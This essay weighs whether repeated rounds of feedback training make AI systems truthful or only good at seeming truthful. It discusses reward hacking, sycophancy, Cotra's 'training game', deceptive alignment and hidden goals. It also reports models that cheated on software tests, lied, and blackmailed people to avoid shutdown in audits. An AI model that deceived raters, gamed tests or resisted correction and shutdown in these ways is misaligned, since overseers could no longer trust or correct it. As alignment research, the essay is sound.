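# Does repeated feedback training make AI systems truthful? The arguments and the evidence on reward hacking

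## How feedback training works and what counts as a round

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when people can recognise a good result but nobody can write a formula for one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method from early work on control problems and Atari games to ChatGPT, which made it famous. Lambert reports that by 2026 the leading language models go through many rounds of training.

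Developers collect feedback on a model, find something they dislike, such as invented facts or flattery, and train it again. Some people expect that repeating this enough will produce a model that tells the truth, while others expect it to produce one that is good at appearing truthful to whoever scores it. Much of the disagreement depends on the details of the training process.

### One round, step by step

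After its first training, on huge amounts of web text, a language model continues text rather than answering questions. When Lambert gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then rambled about Florida's governor, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. So before feedback training, developers train the model to imitate good answers, many of which people wrote for the purpose. The result is the starting *policy*. A policy is the model under training, viewed as a probability distribution over all possible answers to each prompt.

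The standard account of what happens next is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, the model produced between four and nine answers. Raters then ranked the answers by preference. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to do the rating and writing, after a screening test. Ranking saves effort because an ordering of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

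The comparisons go into a *reward model*, a second language model with its output layer altered so that it produces a single number in place of text. The number is the reward, r. What ties it to the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Only differences matter, so a reward of 5 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices raters made. The reward therefore reflects how reliably people prefer an answer, whatever their reasons. If raters pick a false answer over a true one 73% of the time, a perfectly fitted reward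 model scores the false answer one point higher.

In the last step the raters drop out and the reward model stands in for them. The policy answers new prompts (31,000 in InstructGPT's case), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Since the reward model is only an approximation, developers also charge the policy for straying from where it began. The goal is to maximise

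average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. It is the average, over answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, and it is zero when nothing has changed. β is the optimisation pressure, and a large β means a small penalty for moving away from the old distribution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this notation. Lambert and many others use β for the weight of the penalty, so a large β in their formulas corresponds to a small β here.

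This problem has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Real training only approximates the formula, but the formula shows what training aims at, and a small invented case makes it concrete. Suppose the starting policy gives a correct answer 80% of the time and a pleasing but false one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the false one a point higher. With β at 1, the false answer's share rises to 40%. With β at 3 it reaches 83%. Now swap the two rewards, so that the correct answer scores a point higher. The false answer falls to 8% at β = 1 and to about 1% at β = 3. The optimiser is the same in both cases. It has no lean of its own towards truth or towards pleasing, and everything depends on which answer scores higher.

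Shapira and colleagues stress that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but cannot create one. It also cannot produce an answer that started with zero probability. This gives limited protection, because rare answers can quickly become common. When β is 3, an answer that starts at a probability of one in a thousand and scores three points above the alternatives ends at 89%. Somebody testing the starting policy would hardly ever have seen that answer.

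Developers can also apply pressure without retraining the model. In *best-of-N* selection, the starting policy produces N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. N controls the strength of the pressure, as β does. In the invented case, when the false answer scores higher, best-of-4 returns it 59% of the time and best-of-16 returns it 97% of the time.

Programs can grade some tasks. A unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the output) can score a coding answer, and a proof checker can score a proof. Training then needs no comparisons or reward model, and is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Shapira and colleagues argue that if this kind of reward favours wrong answers, somebody specified the checker badly. A reward model that favours wrong answers, by contrast, may accurately reflect what raters like. But about 57% of the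 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where a program has little to check the answer against.

### Three loops that share a name

People who write about feedback training use "iteration" for three different loops, and evidence about one often does not apply to another.

The innermost loop consists of optimisation steps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran 6,000 PPO steps each time they trained a policy. Because the reward model stays fixed during these steps, more steps optimise the policy further against the same scores, including any errors in them.

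A *round* is one pass of the middle loop: collect comparisons on answers from the current policy, update the reward model, and retrain the policy. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, using a large reward model in place of human raters. Developers repeat the loop because optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate when scoring them. Fresh comparisons give it training data on these new answers. Anthropic researchers proposed the procedure as "iterated online RLHF" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their later data contained far more high-quality answers, which they expected would let the reward model learn finer distinctions among good answers. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both this project and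 Meta's Llama 2 ran on a roughly weekly cycle, with crowdworkers talking to the newest models each time. InstructGPT barely used the loop. Ouyang and colleagues note that collecting comparisons and retraining "can be iterated continuously", but most of their comparisons came from models trained only to imitate good answers.

Two projects with the same number of rounds can differ in what they carry from one round to the next. Developers may train the reward model on all the comparisons so far or only on the latest batch. They may continue training the policy from the last round, or restart from the starting policy with the improved reward model. Wolf and colleagues warn that if training continues from the last round's policy, a bad habit from an early round may be impossible to unlearn.

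In the outermost loop, a company releases a model, learns what is wrong with it and repairs it or its successor. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that an update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more eager to please, and that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. By then, Willison (2025) noted, ChatGPT's version of the model had gone through five major updates since its launch. Developers can change anything they like in this loop. OpenAI's plans after the withdrawal included new training techniques and new system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). When a later release behaves better, it is therefore hard to attribute the improvement to the rounds of feedback in particular.

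### What the disputed words mean

A model is *truthful* if what it states is true, and *honest* if what it states matches what it internally represents as true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that states that a plane in the sky is a bird. The statement is untruthful, but it is honest if the system takes the plane for a bird and dishonest if the system has correctly identified it as a plane.

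Truthfulness is easier to check than honesty, because nobody needs to look inside the model. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness for that reason, and said they could not infer their model's beliefs. Evans and colleagues also worry about rewarding honesty alone, because if training rewards a false statement too, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe it.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found a workable way to test whether a model is lying without examining its internals. They ask it a factual question several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent reply as its belief. Then they put the model in a situation that makes a falsehood useful, such as drafting a press statement, and compare the answers. A model that gave the correct US poverty rate in reply to the plain question but a different figure in the press statement would be accurate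 but dishonest. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). These figures show that models can know more without lying less, but they are no guide to current systems because the models date from early 2025 or before.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2017 experiment, people compared short clips of play, and researchers fitted a reward to their choices. People tend to prefer a clip that shows progress, even if nothing of value has happened yet, and a reward fitted to such choices gives a high score for being partway to the goal, as though that were the goal itself. The people chose sensibly, since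 the clips near the key were better, but the resulting policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the score (the proxy reward) keeps rising while the quality it stands for (the true reward) falls. It often involves the length of answers. Suppose raters like thorough answers, and the reward model has learned that longer answers tend to win. Training at first adds useful detail, but later it adds padding, which the reward model still scores highly and a person would not.

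*Sycophancy* is the habit of endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false, such as confirming a sum that contains a mistake. It can arise without any error in the reward model. If raters prefer agreement to correction, a reward model that accurately reflects their preferences will score agreement higher. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed that model's sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

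### Four claims in one

The statement that repeated training "converges on truthful behaviour" combines four claims: that the policy settles, that the reward model comes to match the raters, that the raters' judgement matches the truth, and that the behaviour holds on inputs the model never trained on. Both sides can accept the first claim, and the dispute is over the other three. For a fixed reward and a fixed β, the formula above gives the only distribution the policy can settle on. But in the invented case with β at 3, that distribution gives the false answer 83% of the time.

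InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with one another in only 72.6% of cases, so some of the errors reflect human disagreement. These figures are averages over ordinary answers, while the dispute is about the unusual answers a policy produces after heavy optimisation. In that setting, the 2022 Anthropic project found that its models improved a good deal, but crowdworkers' ratings of them did not match what the reward models had predicted.

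Whether raters' judgements match the truth depends on the raters and on what their employers ask of them. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A preference given under the first instruction is at best indirect evidence about truth. Fresh comparisons can expose a reward model that no longer matches its raters' judgements, but if the raters are wrong, asking the same people again produces the same mistake.

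Some habits learned in training spread to inputs well beyond the training data. InstructGPT's data was over 96% English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could answer questions about computer code, which was also rare in its training. Truthfulness might spread in the same way. But two different habits would earn the same rewards during training: stating what is true, and stating what the grader is likely to accept as true (a form of *reward-seeking*). Both produce the same answer to any question the grader judges correctly, so feedback on those questions doesn't favor either habit.

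## The case that repeated rounds remove unwanted behaviour

People who expect repeated training to work think that it tends to expose a model's faults, that people can recognise most of those faults, and that if some training corrects a model, more training will correct it further. Separate arguments for this view address whether the reward model comes to match the raters' judgements, whether those judgements are right, and whether good behaviour carries over to inputs the model never trained on.

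### Training brings exploits into the open

A reward model is most likely to misjudge answers it has rarely seen. In the earlier example, one such answer rose from one in a thousand to 89% with β at 3. This is bad for users, but it also makes the answer easier for raters to notice. A batch of 1,000 answers from the starting policy would contain about one example, which raters could easily miss, while a batch from the trained policy would contain about 890.

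If the raters then prefer ordinary answers 73% of the time, the refitted reward model scores the exploit one point below them. Retraining from the starting policy, again with β at 3, reduces the exploit to about one answer in 20,000. The more often a policy uses an exploit, the more evidence about it there is in the next reward model's training data.

Repeated rounds can remove unwanted behaviour only if the comparisons come from the current policy and raters dislike the exploit once they see it. Developers also have to keep the old comparisons, or a later reward model may reward old exploits again. New exploits must also become rarer or less serious over time. Experiments with retrained reward models are especially important because if each one has a new weakness as bad as the last, developers will always need another round.

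In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved a version of this idea for *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to copy an expert, such as a driver. Suppose the program errs in a fraction ε of the situations the expert gets into, and the task lasts T steps. One error can put the program in a situation the expert never faced, such as being at the edge of the road. It has no examples to follow there and may err at every later step, so the expected number of errors can grow as εT². With ε at 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

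Their remedy was DAgger (dataset aggregation). The current copy drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new copy and repeats. Given enough rounds, at least one of the copies does worse than the expert by at most about uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost of the rest of the task, and ε is now the error rate of the best available policy on the pooled data. If any slip adds at most two errors before the driver recovers, the bound in the example is 0.2. The bound now grows linearly with T instead of quadratically. But if a single slip can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

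Ross and colleagues trained a program to copy a human driver in a racing game, Super Tux Kart. Collecting more recordings of the human did not stop the program from falling off the track. When it was trained on corrections to its own driving, it had stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

DAgger's theorem limits the gap between the copy and the expert, assuming that the expert can label the situations the copy gets into. Because the expert's labels are the standard of success, the copy also learns the expert's bad habits under the same guarantee. Raters in RLHF also differ from the expert because they compare answers instead of supplying the right one. DAgger therefore supports the general policy of labelling what the learner now does, but it doesn't apply directly to language models.

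In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong and colleagues proved a guarantee for training on comparisons, using the same objective as developers, average reward minus a KL penalty. When training relies on a fixed set of old comparisons, the guarantee requires that set to cover the kinds of answer the best policy would give. Collecting new comparisons in each round removes this requirement. One policy gives the answers that seem best so far, a second gives answers whose relative reward is still uncertain, and raters compare the two, which fills gaps in the data. The number of rounds required grows roughly in proportion to the number of features that determine the reward. Halving the permitted shortfall from the best policy takes about four times as many comparisons.

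The proof assumes that a single fixed reward underlies all the raters' choices, that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance. But real raters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single reward fits that pattern. Ye, Xiong and colleagues therefore later proved a result for a different target, roughly a policy that raters would prefer at least half the time against any rival policy.

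Neither proof assumes anything about truth. If raters prefer a pleasing false answer to a correct one, Xiong's theorem guarantees convergence to a policy that gives the false answer more often than the starting policy did. The proofs are good support for the claims that the policy settles and that the reward model comes to match the raters, but they don't establish whether the raters are reliable.

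### Checking an answer is easier than producing one

In a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued that checking work is easier than producing it for many of the tasks people care about, including alignment research. A teacher who could not draw up an exam timetable for a thousand pupils, for example, can still check whether a timetable puts a pupil in two rooms at once. If Leike is right, raters can keep supervising a model after it has become better than they are at doing the work.

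Raters don't have to be right every time, either. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of picking the true answer, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Fitting a reward model to thousands of noisy choices has a similar effect, so random mistakes mostly cancel out. But if each person has only a 40% chance of picking the true answer, perhaps because they share a misconception, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and asking more people makes the result worse. The argument therefore holds only if raters are right more often than wrong on every kind of question that matters, not just on average across all questions.

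Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, makes a narrower claim in *Corrigibility* (2017). He argues that it is relatively easy to judge from a description of a proposed action whether it misleads somebody, and certainly easier than devising a clever deception. Predicting that people don't want their AI systems to lie to them doesn't require a detailed theory of human values. Since this is a prediction problem, more capable systems should get better at it.

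Christiano was thinking of a system that chooses its actions by predicting how its overseer would respond if asked about them. If such a system is considering an action because it would manipulate the overseer, it has that fact available and can predict the objection. An ordinary RLHF rater sees only the finished answer, and may agree that misleading answers are bad but still fail to spot one. So Christiano's claim is more plausible for raters who get a description of what the model is doing and why than for raters who only choose between two paragraphs of text.

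By January 2026 Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, saw a limit to this approach himself. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that researchers can still read and understand what current models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where quality depends on judgement and there is no clear-cut check, and had made little progress. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels did not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to add. Other methods, such as debate between models, try to make outputs easier to check.

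How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task. A timetable or a formal proof is far easier to check than to produce, but the difference is much smaller for a long historical answer whose sources the rater has no time to read. Where checking is easy, the argument supports the claim that raters' judgements match the truth.

### Honesty may be the simpler habit

When the grader is right, feedback rewards a habit of stating the truth just as much as a habit of stating what the grader will accept. But a network trained on web text has already learned a great deal before raters judge its answers, and training may build some habits more readily than others.

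In *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay, the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that human values can't be very complicated and are easy to learn, because almost everyone in a society shares and understands them and children pick them up within a few years. If honesty is like this, a language model should already have a usable concept of it from text in which people lie, catch each other lying and argue about it. Feedback then only has to connect the model's behaviour to that concept. Belrose and Pope expect this to happen before a model is capable enough to do great harm. They add that a model that has learned morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it grows more powerful.

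Reward models give some support to the idea that feedback can draw on concepts learned in pretraining. Developers train them on comparisons from tens of thousands of prompts, which are far too few to teach an untrained network what a good answer looks like, so most of that knowledge must come from pretraining. But reward models learn to predict what people prefer. Their success shows that pretraining supplies a concept of what people like, and feedback may or may not pick out an accurate concept of honesty from what pretraining supplies.

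Selective deception also seems to take more steps than honesty. Both require finding the answer, but a selectively deceptive model must also estimate what the grader believes and work out whether a falsehood would pass. In another 2023 essay, *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*, Pope gives a reason why training should favour the shorter procedure. A neural network is a stack of layers, and a computation that needs every layer can fit in only one way, while a shorter one can sit at several depths. In a network of 40 layers, a computation that needs 20 consecutive layers has 21 possible positions. More settings of the network's parameters therefore implement the shorter computation, so training is more likely to find one of them.

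Training should also gradually remove parts of a network that lower its score. *Gradient descent*, the standard training method, works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the score, then adjusts all the parameters together. Conjecture, an AI safety company, applies this to a hypothetical "gradient hacker", a part of the network that tries to steer the network's training by making another part give wrong output. It argues that gradient descent would simultaneously weaken the hacker's internal representations, disrupt its inputs, reduce its influence on the other part and make that part less sensitive to it. Belrose and Pope make a similar point about secret plans in general, arguing that training could take the circuitry behind a plan and use it to improve performance instead.

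Some machine-learning researchers also argue that a model can learn many rules early in training and is then likely to keep them. Following a rule such as not threatening the user almost never reduces the model's reward, so later training puts little pressure on the model to replace it. The argument is weaker for honesty, because a small exaggeration will sometimes please a rater.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes a well-known argument that training will probably produce a *schemer*, a model that pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue others. According to that argument, a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, whereas a model that isn't scheming must have benign ones, so there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers. Belrose and Pope object that the same kind of counting would show that neural networks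 never generalise, since far more networks fit the training examples but give nonsense on new ones than get both right. Networks do generalise, so simply counting possibilities is a poor guide to what training finds.

I think this reply successfully answers the counting argument, but removing a reason to expect scheming does not by itself give a reason to expect honesty.

The arguments about gradient descent apply only if the dishonest machinery lowers the model's reward. A circuit that corrupts ordinary answers does, but one that stays idle on nearly every question lowers it very little, so there is little pressure to remove it. Where raters reward a false answer, honesty lowers the score, and gradient descent will weaken honesty instead. The case for honest habits carrying over to new inputs is therefore strongest when raters are nearly always right and their errors are too scattered for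 a model to learn a rule from them.

### A correctable model helps with its own correction

In his essay, Christiano gives a reason to expect errors to shrink even if many remain after the first rounds. He calls an AI system *corrigible* if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, and stay informed and in control. He argues that such systems sit in a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a system that starts close enough to the desired behaviour will move closer to it.

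An agent normally prefers successors that share its own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted copy of what its overseer wants, the distortion persists or grows. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. It may understand these only roughly, but even a rough understanding includes knowing that the overseer wants it to understand them better. Agents with quite different errors can therefore all move toward what the overseer wants. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no lasting damage, rather than along a balance beam.

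He wrote before today's kind of language model existed, and was thinking of AI systems that help to design or supervise their successors, but his argument extends fairly naturally to feedback training. When a rater asks whether an answer contains an invented reference, a corrigible model confirms that it does, and the rater marks down an answer that would otherwise have passed. This brings the raters' judgement closer to the truth. It also helps with inputs outside the training data, if the model reports problems there too.

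In this invented example, the result depends heavily on whether the model helps raters find faults. Suppose 20% of answers contain a fault, raters with the model's help remove half the existing faults each round, and retraining introduces new ones in 1% of answers. The share of faulty answers falls to 11%, then 6.5%, then about 4%, and eventually settles at 2%. If raters without the model's help can find and remove only one fault in twenty, each round removes faults from 1% of answers and adds them to another 1%, so the share stays at 20% however many rounds the developers run.

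Christiano's argument requires a system that accepts correction because its overseer wants it to. If a system instead accepts correction because doing so serves its own long-term goals, a slight difference in goals can turn it and the overseer into adversaries. He also concedes that some small changes would push a system out of the basin, and that his argument mostly covers inputs like those in training. For unusual inputs, he hopes to rely on adversarial training, in which developers search for cases that make the system fail and train on them.

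*Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that many partly learned goals give an AI system a reason to avoid further changes to its goals, because a changed system would no longer pursue the current ones. A half-trained model could therefore be near the desired goal and still resist the next correction. The paper proposes a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, without loss of performance. If it works, developers could deliberately give a model a goal that accepts correction, but this would not show that ordinary rounds of feedback do the same. Developers also cannot measure corrigibility directly, because a model's behaviour under correction does not reveal why it complies.

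### Developers can fix a fault before the next release

The remaining argument concerns the outermost loop, from one release to the next. It requires failures to appear in a mild form before a disastrous one. Four researchers who expected AI safety to be solved "by default" shared this assumption, according to an early 2020 issue of the Alignment Newsletter that summarised conversations with them. They thought sudden jumps in AI capability were relatively unlikely.

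Pope wrote in 2023 that each of OpenAI's assistant models up to GPT-4 had been more robustly aligned than the one before, and that he knew of no strong reason for the trend to reverse suddenly. The trend then reversed for a while. Leike recalls that the first models to undergo heavy reinforcement learning had alarming habits: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot". In 2025 he was worried enough to write an internal memo about them.

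He changed his mind because the problems diminished so quickly. Anthropic measures them by *automated auditing*, in which one model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get the target to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. By this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over roughly the same period.

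Anthropic's fixes for "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, were fairly simple. It added some example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and artificial comparisons for the reward model. Leike reports that the behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. He takes this as evidence that developers can control such faults as reinforcement learning expands, and hopes they can eventually hand much of the research to a trustworthy model.

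A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Leike's team examined the internals of Opus 4.5 and found a dataset that was making it much more likely to notice when it was being evaluated. After they removed the dataset, the model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement, though he does not claim to know whether this holds for other companies' models.

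This is better evidence than an argument about what ought to happen, because the developers named a fault, intervened and measured the result. But Leike calls the audit "very imperfect", and his team uses it to guide the repairs, so training can end up optimising for the audit score. Untruthfulness is also only one of the many kinds of misbehaviour the audit covers. The repairs combined new feedback with new examples and the removal of bad data, so it is hard to say how much repeated feedback would have achieved alone. The evidence most directly supports the claim that good behaviour can extend to inputs outside training, at least to the kinds of scenarios auditors think of trying. Leike adds that it would also be pretty easy to steer the model in the other direction and make an equally capable but malicious version of Claude.

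## The case that training on approval rewards appearing truthful

The opposing view also predicts the falling misbehaviour scores that Leike reports. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes an imaginary company that finds a deceptive answer, changes the training data or the reward, retrains the model and tests it on fresh opportunities to deceive. Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects that the company's tests will eventually find no deception, but that the model will still deceive its raters wherever a falsehood earns more reward and they are unlikely to notice.

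### A model that understands its raters

Cotra's company trains one very large network, first to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at a computer. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the network on a huge range of tasks, including maths puzzles, games, software, business advice and plain questions. Some rewards come from automatic scores and many come from people. For instance, when the model answers a question, it gets a positive reward if raters believe the answer is truthful and a negative one if they believe it is false. Cotra calls this "human feedback on diverse tasks", which is RLHF with harder tasks and a much more capable model.

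She assumes that the company keeps making the model more powerful, that this method is enough to produce a system that can advance science on its own, and that the company takes only the obvious safety precautions. She concludes that under these assumptions AI systems would more likely than not end up seizing control, though she does not claim that companies will race ahead or be so careless. That conclusion depends on further steps about what a model does once people can no longer follow its work. Her argument about truthfulness comes before those steps and does not depend on them.

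The argument does require the model to have *situational awareness*, the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. Cotra thinks that a system able to do scientific research would acquire this easily. It would read about machine learning, write code for training other models, and learn from thousands of judgements what raters look for and miss. She compares it to a literature student who knows how the professor's politics affect the way they mark essays.

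This model will be asked some questions that it can answer correctly but its raters get wrong. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training an AI system in the 1400s. If the system worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward for hiding this than for reporting it. She thinks it would be very surprising if today's raters had no comparable errors. More often, the model could increase its reward in less blatant ways. It could make its work look more careful than it was, or improve the parts of a result that raters can measure at the expense of the parts they can't. In a supply chain, that might mean better daily efficiency but a greater risk of a rare, costly shortage.

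*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a similar case from a 2017 experiment, in which human feedback was supposed to teach a simulated claw to grasp a ball. The policy learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, where it looked as if it was grasping the ball, and the raters approved. This happened without the policy being aware of any deception, because it only had to try the movement and receive a reward.

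Cotra then compares whole strategies. If raters judge correctly on 95 questions out of 100, a model that always tells the truth earns the reward on 95 of them, while a model that states whatever the raters will accept earns it on all 100. She calls the second strategy "playing the training game". The truthful model can match the second model's reward only if the training data contain no question on which a falsehood would score higher and the model can tell that it would.

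### Why better supervision may only change the target

In the appendices to her essay, Cotra considers several obvious remedies, including having well-informed people judge how the model talks to less informed ones. For example, the model could talk to eight-year-olds while eleven-year-olds judge its honesty, then to eleven-year-olds while fourteen-year-olds judge it, and so on. This might teach the model to always be honest, in case someone wiser is checking. But the company cannot extend the chain forever, and a model that understands this can tailor every answer to satisfy the best judges the company could plausibly hire.

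She makes similar objections to asking for justifications and to setting traps. Asking for justifications works well for proofs, but it leaves room for persuasive bad arguments in economics or policy. A trap is a fake opportunity to cheat, with a penalty for taking it. Traps would make the model more cautious, even in some cases where the opportunity was real. But as the model learns things nobody at the company knows, it may find opportunities that nobody there could have faked.

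Penalties have the same weakness, since raters can only penalise what they catch. Suppose a false answer earns g more than a true one if it goes unnoticed and c less if raters catch it, and they catch it with probability p. On average the falsehood pays when

(1 − p) × g > p × c

or, rearranged, when p is below g / (g + c). If g is 1 and c is 9, lying pays when the chance of being caught is under 10%. Raising c to 99 lowers the threshold to 1%. A heavier penalty therefore removes most of the lies that raters have some chance of catching, but no penalty of finite size affects a lie that they have no chance of catching. It also makes a good estimate of p more valuable. Cotra expects the same result if the company goes back and lowers the reward for old answers once it discovers the deception. The most rewarding policy is then one whose deceptions survive later review, so she thinks the penalties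 would make the model more patient.

Ngo and colleagues argue that "penalizing misbehavior rewards subtle misbehavior." They add that supervisors who see misbehaviour decline will struggle to tell whether the policy has improved or has learned which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

### Two reporters

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and plans its actions by predicting what the cameras will show. If it predicts well, it presumably keeps track of where the diamond is. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would look the same.

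The developers want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, so they use examples labelled by people to train a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions about the vault. Two quite different reporters could do well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out about the diamond, while a *human simulator* reports what a person looking at the footage would conclude.

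When the diamond is clearly present or clearly missing, the simulator and the translator both report this correctly and earn the reward. When a picture fools the labellers into marking a missing diamond as present, the simulator agrees with them and earns the reward, while the translator correctly reports that the diamond is missing and loses reward. So the translator never earns more than the simulator on a labelled example, and on a few it earns less. More careful labellers make fewer mistakes, but a simulator can learn to predict their labels too.

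Something other than the labels must therefore determine which reporter training produces. The argument that honesty is the simpler habit would favour the translator, because it does not need a model of a person. But translation could be very complicated if the system represents the vault in terms unlike any that people use. A network trained on human writing also already has much of what it needs to predict human opinions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for a training method that would work in the worst case. They describe a failure they could not rule out, but do not estimate how likely it is.

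### When raters are wrong in a consistent way

Ngo and colleagues describe how a habit of pleasing raters could turn into a goal. They say that a policy has an internally represented goal if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which plans lead to them, and consistently chooses plans that lead to the outcomes it favours. Training is more likely to produce goals that correlate with reward across many tasks. If raters often give rewards based on false beliefs, the goal of being as convincing as possible correlates with reward more closely than the goal of telling the truth.

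This argument requires raters to share mistakes, such as overrating confident answers, because a policy can learn a rule from shared mistakes. More capable models can make the problem worse because they are better at detecting the rule. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers put examples with false labels into language models' prompts. Small models commonly ignored the false labels, while larger ones picked up the pattern and produced more falsehoods. These experiments are only suggestive evidence about feedback training, because the models were following examples in a prompt, not being retrained.

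The paper also describes *deceptive alignment*, in which a policy earns high reward mainly because doing so serves some other goal. Suppose a policy's goal conflicts with its reward. If it considers only the next step, it acts on that goal, loses reward, and training changes it. If it plans further ahead, it can behave exactly as its developers want throughout training. It then earns the full reward, so training does not push it to change the goal, and the developers are more likely to release the model. More rounds of feedback would not help, because every round rewards the good behaviour and the hidden goal together.

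This last step is the most speculative, and the paper cautions that many of its concepts remain abstract or informal. It reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own architecture and training. This result supports the claim about situational awareness but does not show that a model would use such knowledge to protect a goal.

### Ten rounds of selection

An invented example shows how the simpler part of the argument works over several rounds. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are true at first, 30% are crudely false and 10% are convincingly false. Raters approve 70% of the true answers, 20% of the crude falsehoods and 80% of the convincing ones. In each round, training multiplies the share of each kind by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

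After one round the three products are 0.42, 0.06 and 0.08, which add up to 0.56. The true share is 0.42 / 0.56, or 75%. Later rounds continue from there:

| Rounds | True | Crudely false | Convincingly false | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 56% |
| 1 | 75% | 11% | 14% | 66% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 3% | 17% | 70% |
| 10 | 61% | about 0% | 39% | 74% |
| 20 | 29% | about 0% | 71% | 77% |

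Training makes the model more truthful for the first two rounds, because crude falsehoods disappear faster than convincing ones spread. Once the crude ones are nearly gone, convincing falsehoods begin to replace true answers. After ten rounds the model is about as truthful as it was before training, and after fourteen it gives more convincing falsehoods than true answers. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who tracks only the approval rate would think the model was steadily improving.

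The outcome is very different if the raters improve. Suppose that after round three they learn to spot more of the convincing falsehoods and approve only 60% of them. The true share is then 92% after ten rounds and 98% after twenty. Even if the raters improve only after round ten, the true share reaches 88% after ten more rounds. People who expect repeated training to work assume that raters will improve in this way.

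The same arithmetic applies to the formula for KL-penalised training. One round at pressure β multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and divides by a constant, Z₁. If the next round starts from the resulting policy and uses the same reward, it multiplies by exp(β × reward) again and divides by a new constant, Z₂:

probability after two rounds = starting probability × exp(2β × reward) / (Z₁ × Z₂)

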